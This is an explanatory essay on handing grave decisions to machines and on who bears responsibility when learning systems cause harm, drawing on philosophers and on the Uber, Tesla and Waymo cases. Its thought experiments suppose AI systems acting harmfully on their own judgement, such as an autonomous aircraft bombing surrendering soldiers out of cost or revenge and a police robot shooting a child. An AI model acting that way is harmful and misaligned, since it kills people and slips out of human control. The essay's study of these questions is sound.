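A stronger reply is that many officials do not bear this weight now. A judge with forty cases to hear before lunch may barely look up, and a clerk who refuses to pay for a treatment may never meet the patient. If a machine replaced them, the defendant and the patient would lose little of what Susienka values. She can answer that these officials are failing in a duty that they, unlike a machine, could learn to fulfil. That is a good reason to hire more judges and clerks, but a weaker reason to keep the present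 arrangements until that happens.

Susienka's premises also allow a person to rely on a machine, because they require somebody to take responsibility for the decision but not to work it out alone. A doctor might consider a program's recommendation, check that it suits the patient, remain willing to reject it, and explain it to her in person. Susienka doubts that this would work in practice, because people who can override a machine seldom do. This is a serious worry about how hospitals and courts operate, but it doesn't show that relying on a machine is wrong in itself.

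The other half of her argument concerns the people who hand decisions over:

1. A life worthy of human dignity includes exercising moral judgement and sharing responsibility for one's society.
2. People who routinely leave grave decisions to machines do less of both.
3. So they diminish themselves, even if the machines decide well.

Susienka draws on John Dewey, who thought that democracy needed every adult to help form the values people live by, and that it declined when people lost their sense of "effective responsibility". Someone who has to apply a law to a particular person may also start to wonder whether the law is good. Susienka mentions Americans who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act, which required people to help return those who had escaped from slavery. A machine that applied the Act perfectly would have sent back everyone it covered.

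This half of the argument depends on how much people delegate. A judge who leaves routine matters to a program may have more time and energy for difficult cases, much as Wood and Rebera's commander saves her judgement by letting a system handle incoming missiles. Whether delegation weakens people's judgement is also partly an empirical question. If the machine is better, leaving the choice to a person gives patients and defendants worse decisions so that the decider can practise moral judgement.

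### The patient who prefers the machine

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some grave matters, and that the public should discuss which ones. She names two earlier writers, John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq, as advocates of such a right. This is accurate for Tasioulas, a philosopher who thinks that the way somebody reaches a decision can matter as well as the result. But Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued almost the opposite in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered several possible grounds for the right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and found that none justified it in general. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. (A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people it rates at 30 per cent go on to offend.)

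The dispute matters to a patient who wants the more accurate machine. Suppose a program misses 5 tumours in 100 and her doctor misses 15, and she would rather get a correct diagnosis from something that doesn't care about her than a wrong one from somebody who does. If the hospital insists on the doctor, it triples the chance that a tumour goes unnoticed, to show her a kind of respect she has said she doesn't need. If the right to a human decision exists for her benefit, she should be able to waive it, as defendants in many courts can waive trial by jury. Susienka agrees that people who want an AI judge should be able to have one. Another patient might choose differently, especially if the doctor missed only 6 tumours in 100.

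In other cases a person's preference for the machine is less decisive. Sparrow discusses civilians in a war zone who would prefer autonomous weapons because soldiers would put them in more danger. He thinks this consent is close to coerced, because the army offering the choice also creates the danger. Their preference may be rational, but it does not justify the attack. The hospital did not cause the patient's tumour, so her choice does not have this problem. A defendant who prefers a machine because local judges treat people of his race more harshly is more like the civilians. The state may have good reason to grant his request, but it is still responsible for how its judges behave. Some decisions also affect several people who disagree. In a custody case, a mother may want the program to decide and a father may want a judge, and neither can waive the other's right.

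### Limits that nobody could waive

A limit on what governments may delegate would be different from a right, because no individual could give it up. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, propose such a limit and call it the "non-delegable core". It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. They hold that a person must be present in the act of deciding these matters, however capable the machines become. (They also think that millions of small decisions, such as which posts a platform removes, can together have grave effects on public debate, and that people must monitor the overall pattern.)

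Weizenbaum thought computers should not make certain decisions because they lacked wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open whether machines might decide better than people, but argue that authority is legitimate only if citizens can trace it to someone they can punish, remove or overrule. They concede that a program may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but say that this improves its decisions without making anyone answerable for them. They do not think it is enough that people wrote the program's rules, because they are concerned with cases in which no one could have written adequate rules beforehand. They also find it paradoxical that the better a system performs, the harder it becomes to justify overruling it.

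The proposal has two weaknesses. First, its list, taken literally, covers most of what governments do to individuals. A fine from a speed camera is an exercise of coercive power, but few people think that an official should have to watch each car. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field for later work. Second, accountability does not seem to require somebody to be present, since ministers already answer for thousands of decisions that they never see. But an official made each of those decisions and can answer for it too, so the argument depends on whether anyone can fairly answer for a decision made by a program.

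Pope Leo XIV took a similar position on 30 October 2026, when he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". This is less than Engin and colleagues ask for, because a person on the loop could provide oversight without making the decision. He went further on weapons, repeating his call to ban lethal autonomous ones.

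One of his reasons, that machines "do not know from within" what love, friendship or responsibility mean, resembles the one Padilha gave for the film's Dreyfus Act. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter about the Pope, also reports his warning that a person on a target list risks being "reduced to a mere data point". His view that machines are only tools is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's first argument, in which the robot does the killing, but it fits the second, in which people show contempt by choosing to use the robot.

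### What people's aversion to machines can show

Many people share the Pope's doubts. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) ran nine studies on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked letting machines make these decisions, even when the results were good. The aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Limiting machines to advice, or making them seem more expert or more capable of feeling, showed some promise in reducing the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

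Later studies found similar reactions. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) describes a case that Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues studied, in which a chief physician tells a nurse to give medication to a patient who does not want it. People were more willing to accept forced medication from a human nurse than from a robot. This held whether or not the patient survived and however competent the robot seemed.

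These results are evidence that many people object to machines making these decisions for reasons other than their mistakes, but they cannot show that the objection is right. Susienka cites the philosopher John Harris, who criticised a large online survey about whom driverless cars should spare. He pointed out that a preference does not become moral because millions of people share it. Finding a psychological cause for the objection is not a reason to dismiss it either. People may object because they think machines cannot feel, and they may be correct about that.

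Experiments can also test philosophical arguments that rest on claims about what people think. Sparrow's second argument, for example, depends on people regarding killing by robot as contemptuous. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo reports experiments that randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge either a person's actions or a machine's. Participants tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome. If so, people do not ordinarily think of a machine as a kind of sociopath, which weakens the comparison Purves and his colleagues relied on.

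Experiments can also show that people object to a way of deciding rather than to the machine. Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels (2022) found that people expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and dislike this approach to moral trade-offs. Participants also disapproved of human employees trained to decide the same way. Spooner's complaint in *I, Robot*, that the robot simply compared two chances of survival, would apply equally to a lifeguard who did the same.

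Attitudes may also be changing. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion, Gray and others, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Giving advice differs from making decisions, but if people came to accept machines' decisions too, Sparrow's argument from convention would lose much of its force. Susienka's argument would keep its force because it concerns what people owe one another. She mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and wonders how much the result reflects people's mistrust of each other.

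## Who can be blamed when the machine decided

Engin and colleagues want somebody to answer for every grave decision a government makes. But blaming a person is fair only if they had knowledge and control, and that applies to decisions made by a program too. Suppose two drivers each run over a child. One was texting. She knew the danger and could have put her phone down, so she deserves blame. The other doesn't, because she discovered only at the crossing that somebody had cut her brake cables overnight, and by then she could not stop.

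But ignorance is not always an excuse. A driver who has ignored a brake warning light for a month may not know that her brakes are about to fail, but she should have found out.

### Matthias's dilemma

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines weaken both conditions. He began with machines that do not learn. The user can learn from the instructions what to expect, so control passes from the maker to her. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is responsible. A technician who steers a Mars rover by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, may lose it in a hole during a sandstorm through no fault of his own.

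Matthias then imagined a rover that steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. If this rover falls into a hole, it is not because the technician gave a wrong command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also imagined a robot pet, modelled on Sony's robot dog AIBO, that experiments with ways of walking. It discovers that galloping saves battery power and, while galloping, runs into a small child.

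When a machine learns, its maker knows less about how it works and has less control over what it does. Neural networks are opaque even to their programmers, and a machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors to improve, so its maker cannot remove them all beforehand. Adding a human supervisor often defeats the purpose, as with one of Matthias's examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no pathologist. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He called this the responsibility gap.

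The robot pet is a weaker example than it looks. Its maker could not have known that it would run into the child. But the company sold a machine that tries out new movements in homes with children, and could have limited its speed. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, points out that unpredictability alone is not an excuse. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does.

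Suppose tests show that one pet in 100,000 injures a child each year, and the company sells a million. It should expect its pets to injure about ten children a year, though it does not know which ones. Matthias thought such figures did not help with responsibility, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But blame for taking a risk has never required that kind of certainty, and a drunk driver can be blamed without knowing whom she will hit.

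People can often fairly blame those who decided to build, sell or use the machine. But there is no one to fairly blame when those people took every reasonable care and the machine still did something that would be a serious wrong if a person had done it.

### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Robert Sparrow built an argument against autonomous weapons on a case like this, nine years before his objection about respect. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted revenge for other robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked whom to try in this case, and argued as follows:

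1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what the aircraft did.
3. Nor is the officer who sent it.
4. Nor is the aircraft itself.
5. So nobody is, and armies may not use such weapons.

The first premise is partly about respect. Sparrow thought that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone takes responsibility for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who did it and why. There is also a practical reason for the premise, since armies cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them. He accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault, and objected only to weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible.

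If the programmers warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong people, the army took on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor wanted, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer seems a better candidate, because officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepted this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thought it failed for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. Past some point, we would be punishing her for decisions she did not control.

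An army could lock up or scrap the aircraft, but Sparrow thought that punishment has to make the offender suffer. The suffering must also be real enough that people would feel they had gravely wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so the army would gain nothing by sending it in a soldier's place.

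Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers. A child can make decisions that his commander does not control, but he does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow thought that robots would be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could punish the officer anyway, but that would be unfair to her instead of to the victims.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the one about the officer. It depends on the difference between a weapon that is unpredictable and one that really chooses, and Sparrow admitted that the nature of this choice "must remain somewhat mysterious". He also said that the weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, so his argument does not apply to a system that only selects which incoming missile to shoot down.

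### Four gaps in one killing

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that Matthias and Sparrow were describing only one of several problems. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An invented case can show how these differ. A city's police force buys patrol robots that keep learning in service. After months of patrols, one of them has learned that people who crouch behind cars and point things are usually about to shoot. It kills a ten-year-old boy who is aiming a water pistol at his friend.

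*Culpability* means deserving blame, and everyone in this case has an excuse. The engineers tested the robot carefully and did not foresee what it would learn. The police chief relied on their tests. The officer watching its camera had half a second to react. If all these excuses are good, there is a culpability gap. Such gaps existed before learning machines. In a large organisation, dozens of people may each contribute a little to a disaster without anyone doing enough to deserve blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that these gaps leave people with less reason to be careful and victims with less chance of compensation.

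*Moral accountability* is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. When a sergeant visits the boy's parents, they ask why the robot fired, and she cannot tell them. Even if the chief were plainly culpable for ignoring a warning that the robots were unsafe, the parents would still not know why the robot shot their son.

*Public accountability* is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a public body. The city council summons the chief, who refers its members to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer replies that the software is a trade secret. In this version the engineers may fully understand the shooting. The gap comes from a contract, and the council could close it by refusing to buy software on those terms. Matthias also emphasised power when he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people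 "who can afford to ignore every rule".

*Active responsibility* is the duty to prevent harm, and the gap in it opened before the shooting. The engineers assumed that the police would keep the robots away from places where children play. The police assumed that the engineers had dealt with toys. Nobody thought it was their job to ask. People may also know their duty but lack the training or will to do it.

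People who fail in their active responsibility can weaken their own excuses. If the chief should have asked what the robot would do when it met a child with a toy, his ignorance does not excuse him, just as ignorance does not excuse the driver who ignored her warning light. Some apparent culpability gaps are therefore cases of negligence that nobody has investigated.

Better explanations would not close every responsibility gap. If engineers worked out afterwards why the robot fired, the parents would have an answer, but nobody would be culpable if nobody could have known beforehand that it would fire. A chief who knowingly deploys an unpredictable robot is culpable even if nobody can ever explain the shot. As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system, including the people in it, for what they call "meaningful human control".

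### Whether the people who send the machine escape blame

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They accept that immature killers can leave a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England. If their parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible. But adults arm child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and forced them to fight, and Kony and his officers are responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, and an army that sends out an incompetent robot is negligent in the same way.

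This is a good answer when sending the robot was wrong. But suppose long trials had shown that the aircraft spared surrendering soldiers more reliably than the army's pilots did. Sending it would not have been negligent, and the comparison with Kony would not help us find anyone to blame when it bombed the column.

Simpson and Müller accept that an autonomous weapon could kill people without anyone being to blame, but deny that this makes such weapons wrong. They compare such deaths to those caused by a bridge that collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. The builder is to blame if he put too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is to blame if he took a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge marked for five. If everyone met a reasonable standard, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, without deserving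 blame for selling a drug that does far more good than harm.

They think governments should set the standard for weapons, engineers should build to it, and officers should use a weapon only in the conditions it was tested for. Anyone who falls short is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part, some wrongful deaths will still occur, but nobody will be to blame for them. The standard must require that the weapon put enemy civilians at less risk than an army of people would, and at as little risk as the technology allows.

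Simpson and Müller require more than a lower death toll. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another brings the total down to 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Those people have a complaint, even though the total is lower. Simpson and Müller think robots can avoid this objection because the army's own soldiers would face no risk and enemy civilians would face less than before.

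This principle is stricter than an accuracy test. Suppose that over ten years a city's officers would mistakenly shoot 18 adults and 2 children, and robots would mistakenly shoot 5 of each. The total falls from 20 to 10, but the risk to children more than doubles. On Simpson and Müller's view, the city should not use the robots until somebody fixes this. A report that gave only the total would not show the increased risk to children.

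Like Oldman's case for robot soldiers, their comparison assumes that the same war would happen either way, and they concede they have not answered this objection. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that "as low as technologically feasible" sounds like a question for engineers, who might honestly believe they had done enough when the public would disagree. Courts have faced this problem with doctors and moved away from letting the profession alone decide what counts as malpractice.

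### Accepting the blame in advance

Another way to meet Sparrow's first premise is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with him that the programmers and the machine cannot be responsible, and that somebody must be. They propose that a president or general sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. Sparrow thought it unfair to punish an officer for acts she did not control, but this officer would have agreed to it, as a ship's captain accepts responsibility for her crew when she takes command. She would also get the credit if the robots behaved well. Under this proposal, the robots should not be used if nobody will sign, and Champagne and Tonkens do not themselves endorse using them.

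The proposal would make officers more careful, and victims would know whom to hold to account. But consent cannot make someone culpable. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence is still not guilty of his crime. The general may deserve blame for choosing to send the robots if she knew the risk and could have refused, but she would deserve it whether or not she had signed anything. Her signature makes her liable to pay, resign or go to prison, which is useful, but it does not close the culpability gap.

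It could also turn into scapegoating. A junior officer whose career depends on signing has not really volunteered. She might take the blame for her superiors, as Murphy would have for OmniCorp. Champagne and Tonkens say anyone who forces another person to sign should be responsible instead, but subtler pressure would be hard to prove.

### People as supervisors

Nyholm thinks the debate exaggerates how independently these machines act. He distinguishes kinds of agency by what an agent can do. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket already pursues a goal. A more advanced agent also follows rules while pursuing its goal, and may do so under the supervision of an authority who can stop it. A *responsible* agent can understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. In Nyholm's view, an automated car or a military robot is a supervised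 agent at most. It acts together with people who start it, watch it and manage it, so he looks for responsibility among the people in charge of the collaboration.

Some philosophers object that a machine cannot collaborate, because it does not share anyone's aims, and prefer to call it an instrument. This changes little about who can be blamed, since someone who uses an instrument carelessly is also responsible.

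The more serious difficulty is that "supervision" covers very different arrangements. A team that reviews a car's behaviour every week, and can update its software or take it off the road, has a good deal of control over how the car drives in general but none over a particular accident. The officer with half a second to stop the police robot is called a supervisor but has almost no control over what it does. Nyholm's account identifies the right group of people, but each person's share of the blame still depends on what they could have known and done.

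### Denying the gap, or blaming the machine

Daniel Tigard denies that there is any gap to fill. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he opposes both the pessimists who would halt AI because of the gap and the optimists who hope to bridge it. John Danaher, a law lecturer at the University of Galway, summarises Tigard's reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). On his account, Tigard argues that if people can trace a harm to someone, that person is responsible and nothing is missing. If they can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one.

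If a robot kills someone and nobody is to blame, the absence of a culprit is not an injustice, just as it isn't when lightning kills someone. But unlike a lightning strike, replacing police officers with robots is a city's choice. An officer who shoots a child can explain, apologise and perhaps stand trial. If a robot takes the officer's job, there may be nobody who can do so. Residents can object to this in advance, even if they accept that nobody is to blame once a robot has fired.

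Tigard also suggests that some machines might bear some kinds of responsibility. Christian List, a philosopher known for his work on groups as agents, goes further. According to Danaher, List thinks some AI systems can plausibly be treated like companies or states, which people already hold responsible although they have no single mind. If so, people could fill the responsibility gap by holding the robot itself responsible.

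The comparison with companies works better for some purposes than for others. A robot that the law treated as a person could carry insurance and pay the boy's parents. Matthias's *From coder to creator* (2009) similarly proposed criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, which would avoid the question of whether they have minds. But Champagne and Tonkens point out that a fine works on a company because the people who own and run it lose money. A robot has no such people, and someone else would have to pay for its insurance. Companies are also a worrying model because their size and complexity already make it hard to find a culpable person. A manufacturer would have good reason to welcome a law that put the blame on its product.

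### Whether some gaps are welcome

In earlier work, Danaher worried about a *retribution gap*, in which people harmed by a robot want somebody punished, although the robot is not a fit target and no person is fully to blame. Compensation from a fund might not satisfy them, and they might blame whoever was nearest. But in his 2022 paper, he argues that a responsibility gap can sometimes be good.

His argument concerns tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. A doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. She may have good reasons for saving the younger, but her duty to the older patient does not disappear. Danaher follows the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared such conflicts to conflicts between desires. Someone who learns that his wedding was on a Saturday stops believing that it was on a Friday. Someone who chooses a beach holiday over a summer in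 New York may go on wishing he had gone to New York. The argument then runs:

1. Tragic choices are common, especially when officials divide scarce resources, and making them burdens people with guilt and blame.
2. People can deny that the choice is tragic, make it and live with the burden, or hand it to someone else.
3. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, as when Facebook's moderators look at disturbing material so that other users need not.
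4. A machine can make the choice without suffering.
5. So it is sometimes better to let a machine choose, and to accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

The argument depends on the gap, because if a hospital let a program choose between the two patients and then blamed the doctor for its choice, she would be no better off. Danaher limits his claim to tragic choices and to machines that people have good reason to trust. He also thinks people should keep making some hard choices so that they do not lose the ability.

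Danaher considers the objection that a hospital could simply draw lots. He agrees that this is sometimes best, but a lottery is a poor way to divide a budget among treatments that differ in cost and benefit. Another objection is that the responsibility gap would help people who want to escape blame. Philosophers call this *agency laundering* and give the example of Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithm after it had let advertisers target antisemites. Danaher answers that an institution should have to show publicly, before it delegates a choice, that the choice really is tragic, and that an insurance fund could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

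The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that nobody can delegate responsibility. If a hospital's managers would have been responsible for dividing the budget themselves, they are still responsible when they have a program do it. Danaher replies that two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field choose to use her, but do not choose where she draws the line. However, the arbitrator can be held responsible for where she draws it, and a program cannot. Danaher's better reply is that managers who face a choice with no right answer should not be blamed for the outcome in the first place.

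Even if Danaher is right, his argument only excuses the managers from blame. Patients who lose their treatment may accept that nobody did wrong and still want to know why the money went elsewhere. Danaher's case for welcoming some culpability gaps does not cover gaps in accountability.

Danaher seems to want both, as his answer to one objection shows. Critics say that programs make tragic choices starker because someone has to write down how much each value counts, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Danaher replies that designers can leave the weights obscure, and that this is sometimes preferable. But he also says people should delegate only when they are confident that the system takes the competing values seriously. It is hard to see how they could be confident of that if the system is built to conceal how it weighs those values. Susienka would object even if the weights were disclosed,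 because she thinks a patient is owed someone who bears the burden of the decision.

None of this excuses the killing of the boy with the water pistol. Nobody had to choose between two wrongs, because the robot misjudged the danger.

### Control over the shot and control over the robot

These replies differ in the control they require people to have. Nyholm's supervisors must be able to control the machine while it is running, or at least correct it before it does the same thing again. Simpson and Müller's regulators, engineers and officers need no control over any particular shot, but they must be able to set standards, meet them, and keep the weapon out of conditions it was not tested for. Champagne and Tonkens say their volunteer needs no causal link to what the robots do, but her consent means little unless she has the information to judge the risk and the power to prevent the robots'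 deployment. Danaher's managers deliberately give up control over the outcome, but they need control over whether to delegate, or they could not answer for that decision either. Only List's proposal does not require any person to have control, because the machine itself would be responsible.

After the police robot kills the boy, the easiest person to blame is the officer who was watching its camera, since her name is in the log. Danaher calls her position a *moral crumple zone*, a term he takes from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. The officer could not have stopped the shot, and she did not decide to put a robot that was still learning on a street where children play. The parents would do better to ask who approved that decision, what that person knew, and whether he could have said no.

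## Who has answered for automated decisions so far

Since 2018, courts, prosecutors, regulators and parliaments have dealt with cases involving automated decisions. They have sometimes looked beyond the person closest to the decision when deciding who was responsible. People can answer for a decision by paying, explaining, apologising, resigning or going to prison, but someone who does one of these may not do the others.

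### The nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that operators who take the blame for failures they barely controlled act as a "moral crumple zone". They protect the machine's reputation, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, thought there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a headline. Managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had not shut the reactor down to fix it.

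Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Regulators had certified the autopilot on the assumption that a pilot could take over, so by that standard it had worked correctly and only the pilots could have failed. But Airbus already knew that the sensors iced up and had begun to replace them.

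Elish does not think crumple zones appear after every accident. In the mid-1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced them to the software. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mostly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

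Elish's concept covers two situations. In the first, the operator could not have prevented the harm, as with the officer who had half a second to stop the police robot, and blaming them is a mistake. In the second, the operator could have prevented the harm, but people further away also made the failure likely and escape notice, so blaming the operator is fair but incomplete. The Air France pilots are closer to the second, since she accepts that they had enough information to recover from the stall.

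### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in the United States without assigning fault. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classed her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the driver instead. Vasquez, who had been looking down for about five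 seconds, looked up a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, although her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on another phone. In police tests at the scene, an officer at the wheel could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have covered in nearly ten seconds at 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez was therefore more like the driver who was texting than the one whose brake cables had been cut.

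But Uber had made her failure more likely and more dangerous. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy. Drivers often met people crossing outside crosswalks, yet Uber changed the software to allow for this only after Herzberg's death. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

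The consequences were much less evenly spread. Eleven days after the crash, a lawyer for Herzberg's family said the matter had been "resolved" but did not reveal the terms (Vanian, 2018, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*). A year later, the prosecutor Sheila Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, giving no reasons beyond a thorough review of the evidence (Polk, 2019). Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes her lawyer as saying that, with one person in the car, a death was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor in her case replied that Vasquez had had "one job and one job only".

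The prosecutor was right about Vasquez, and Vasquez's lawyer had a good case against Uber. Vasquez deserved some blame. She was a moral crumple zone only in the sense that she alone faced a criminal charge for a danger that managers had helped create. Without knowing Polk's reasons, nobody outside her office can tell whether those managers had a good excuse or whether the law just makes it hard to convict a company.

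### How a Florida jury divided the fault

The death of Naibel Benavides Leon in Florida also involved a distracted driver and a car that was partly driving itself, but this time the manufacturer faced a jury. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo on Autopilot. Despite its name, Autopilot only assists a driver, who must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through a stop sign at 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and killed Benavides, 22, who was standing beside it. It also badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

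Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because it warns drivers to keep their eyes on the road. McGee accepted responsibility but testified that he had "trusted the technology too much", as Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) reports. The victims' lawyers focused on the design. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the judge let the jury consider two possible defects. Drivers could switch Autopilot on where Tesla had not designed it to work, including the road where McGee crashed, and it arguably did too little to check that they were paying attention. In three months, it had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, once on the drive that ended in the crash. Each time, he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

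In August 2025, the jury set compensation at $129 million and found Tesla 33 per cent at fault, so Tesla owes about $43 million of it. McGee had already settled with the victims. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

Tesla may still pay less. Before the trial, the two sides agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla applies that limit to its own $43 million share of the compensation, which would cap punitive damages at $129 million and cut its total to $172 million. The victims apply it to the full compensation, also $129 million, which would put the cap at $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded.

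Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

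The case for punishing Tesla depends on what it knew and did, while its share of the blame affects how much compensation it owes. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the recklessness of the driver, McGee, does not make Tesla's conduct any better. If two people each carelessly leave a gate open and a child wanders through both gates, neither person is less careless because of the other.

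The trial also gave the family an explanation. The victims' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from the seconds before the crash, and a data expert they had hired recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. "We finally learned what happened that night," said Benavides' sister, Neima. Many similar cases against Tesla had ended in dismissal or settlement, and a company can pay a family in a private settlement without disclosing what went wrong.

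### Cars with no driver to fine

A driverless car has no operator to take the blame, and for a while there was nobody to fine either. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had to let it go because they could not write a ticket without a driver.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the rules let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and let the department restrict part of a driverless fleet's operations when public safety requires it.

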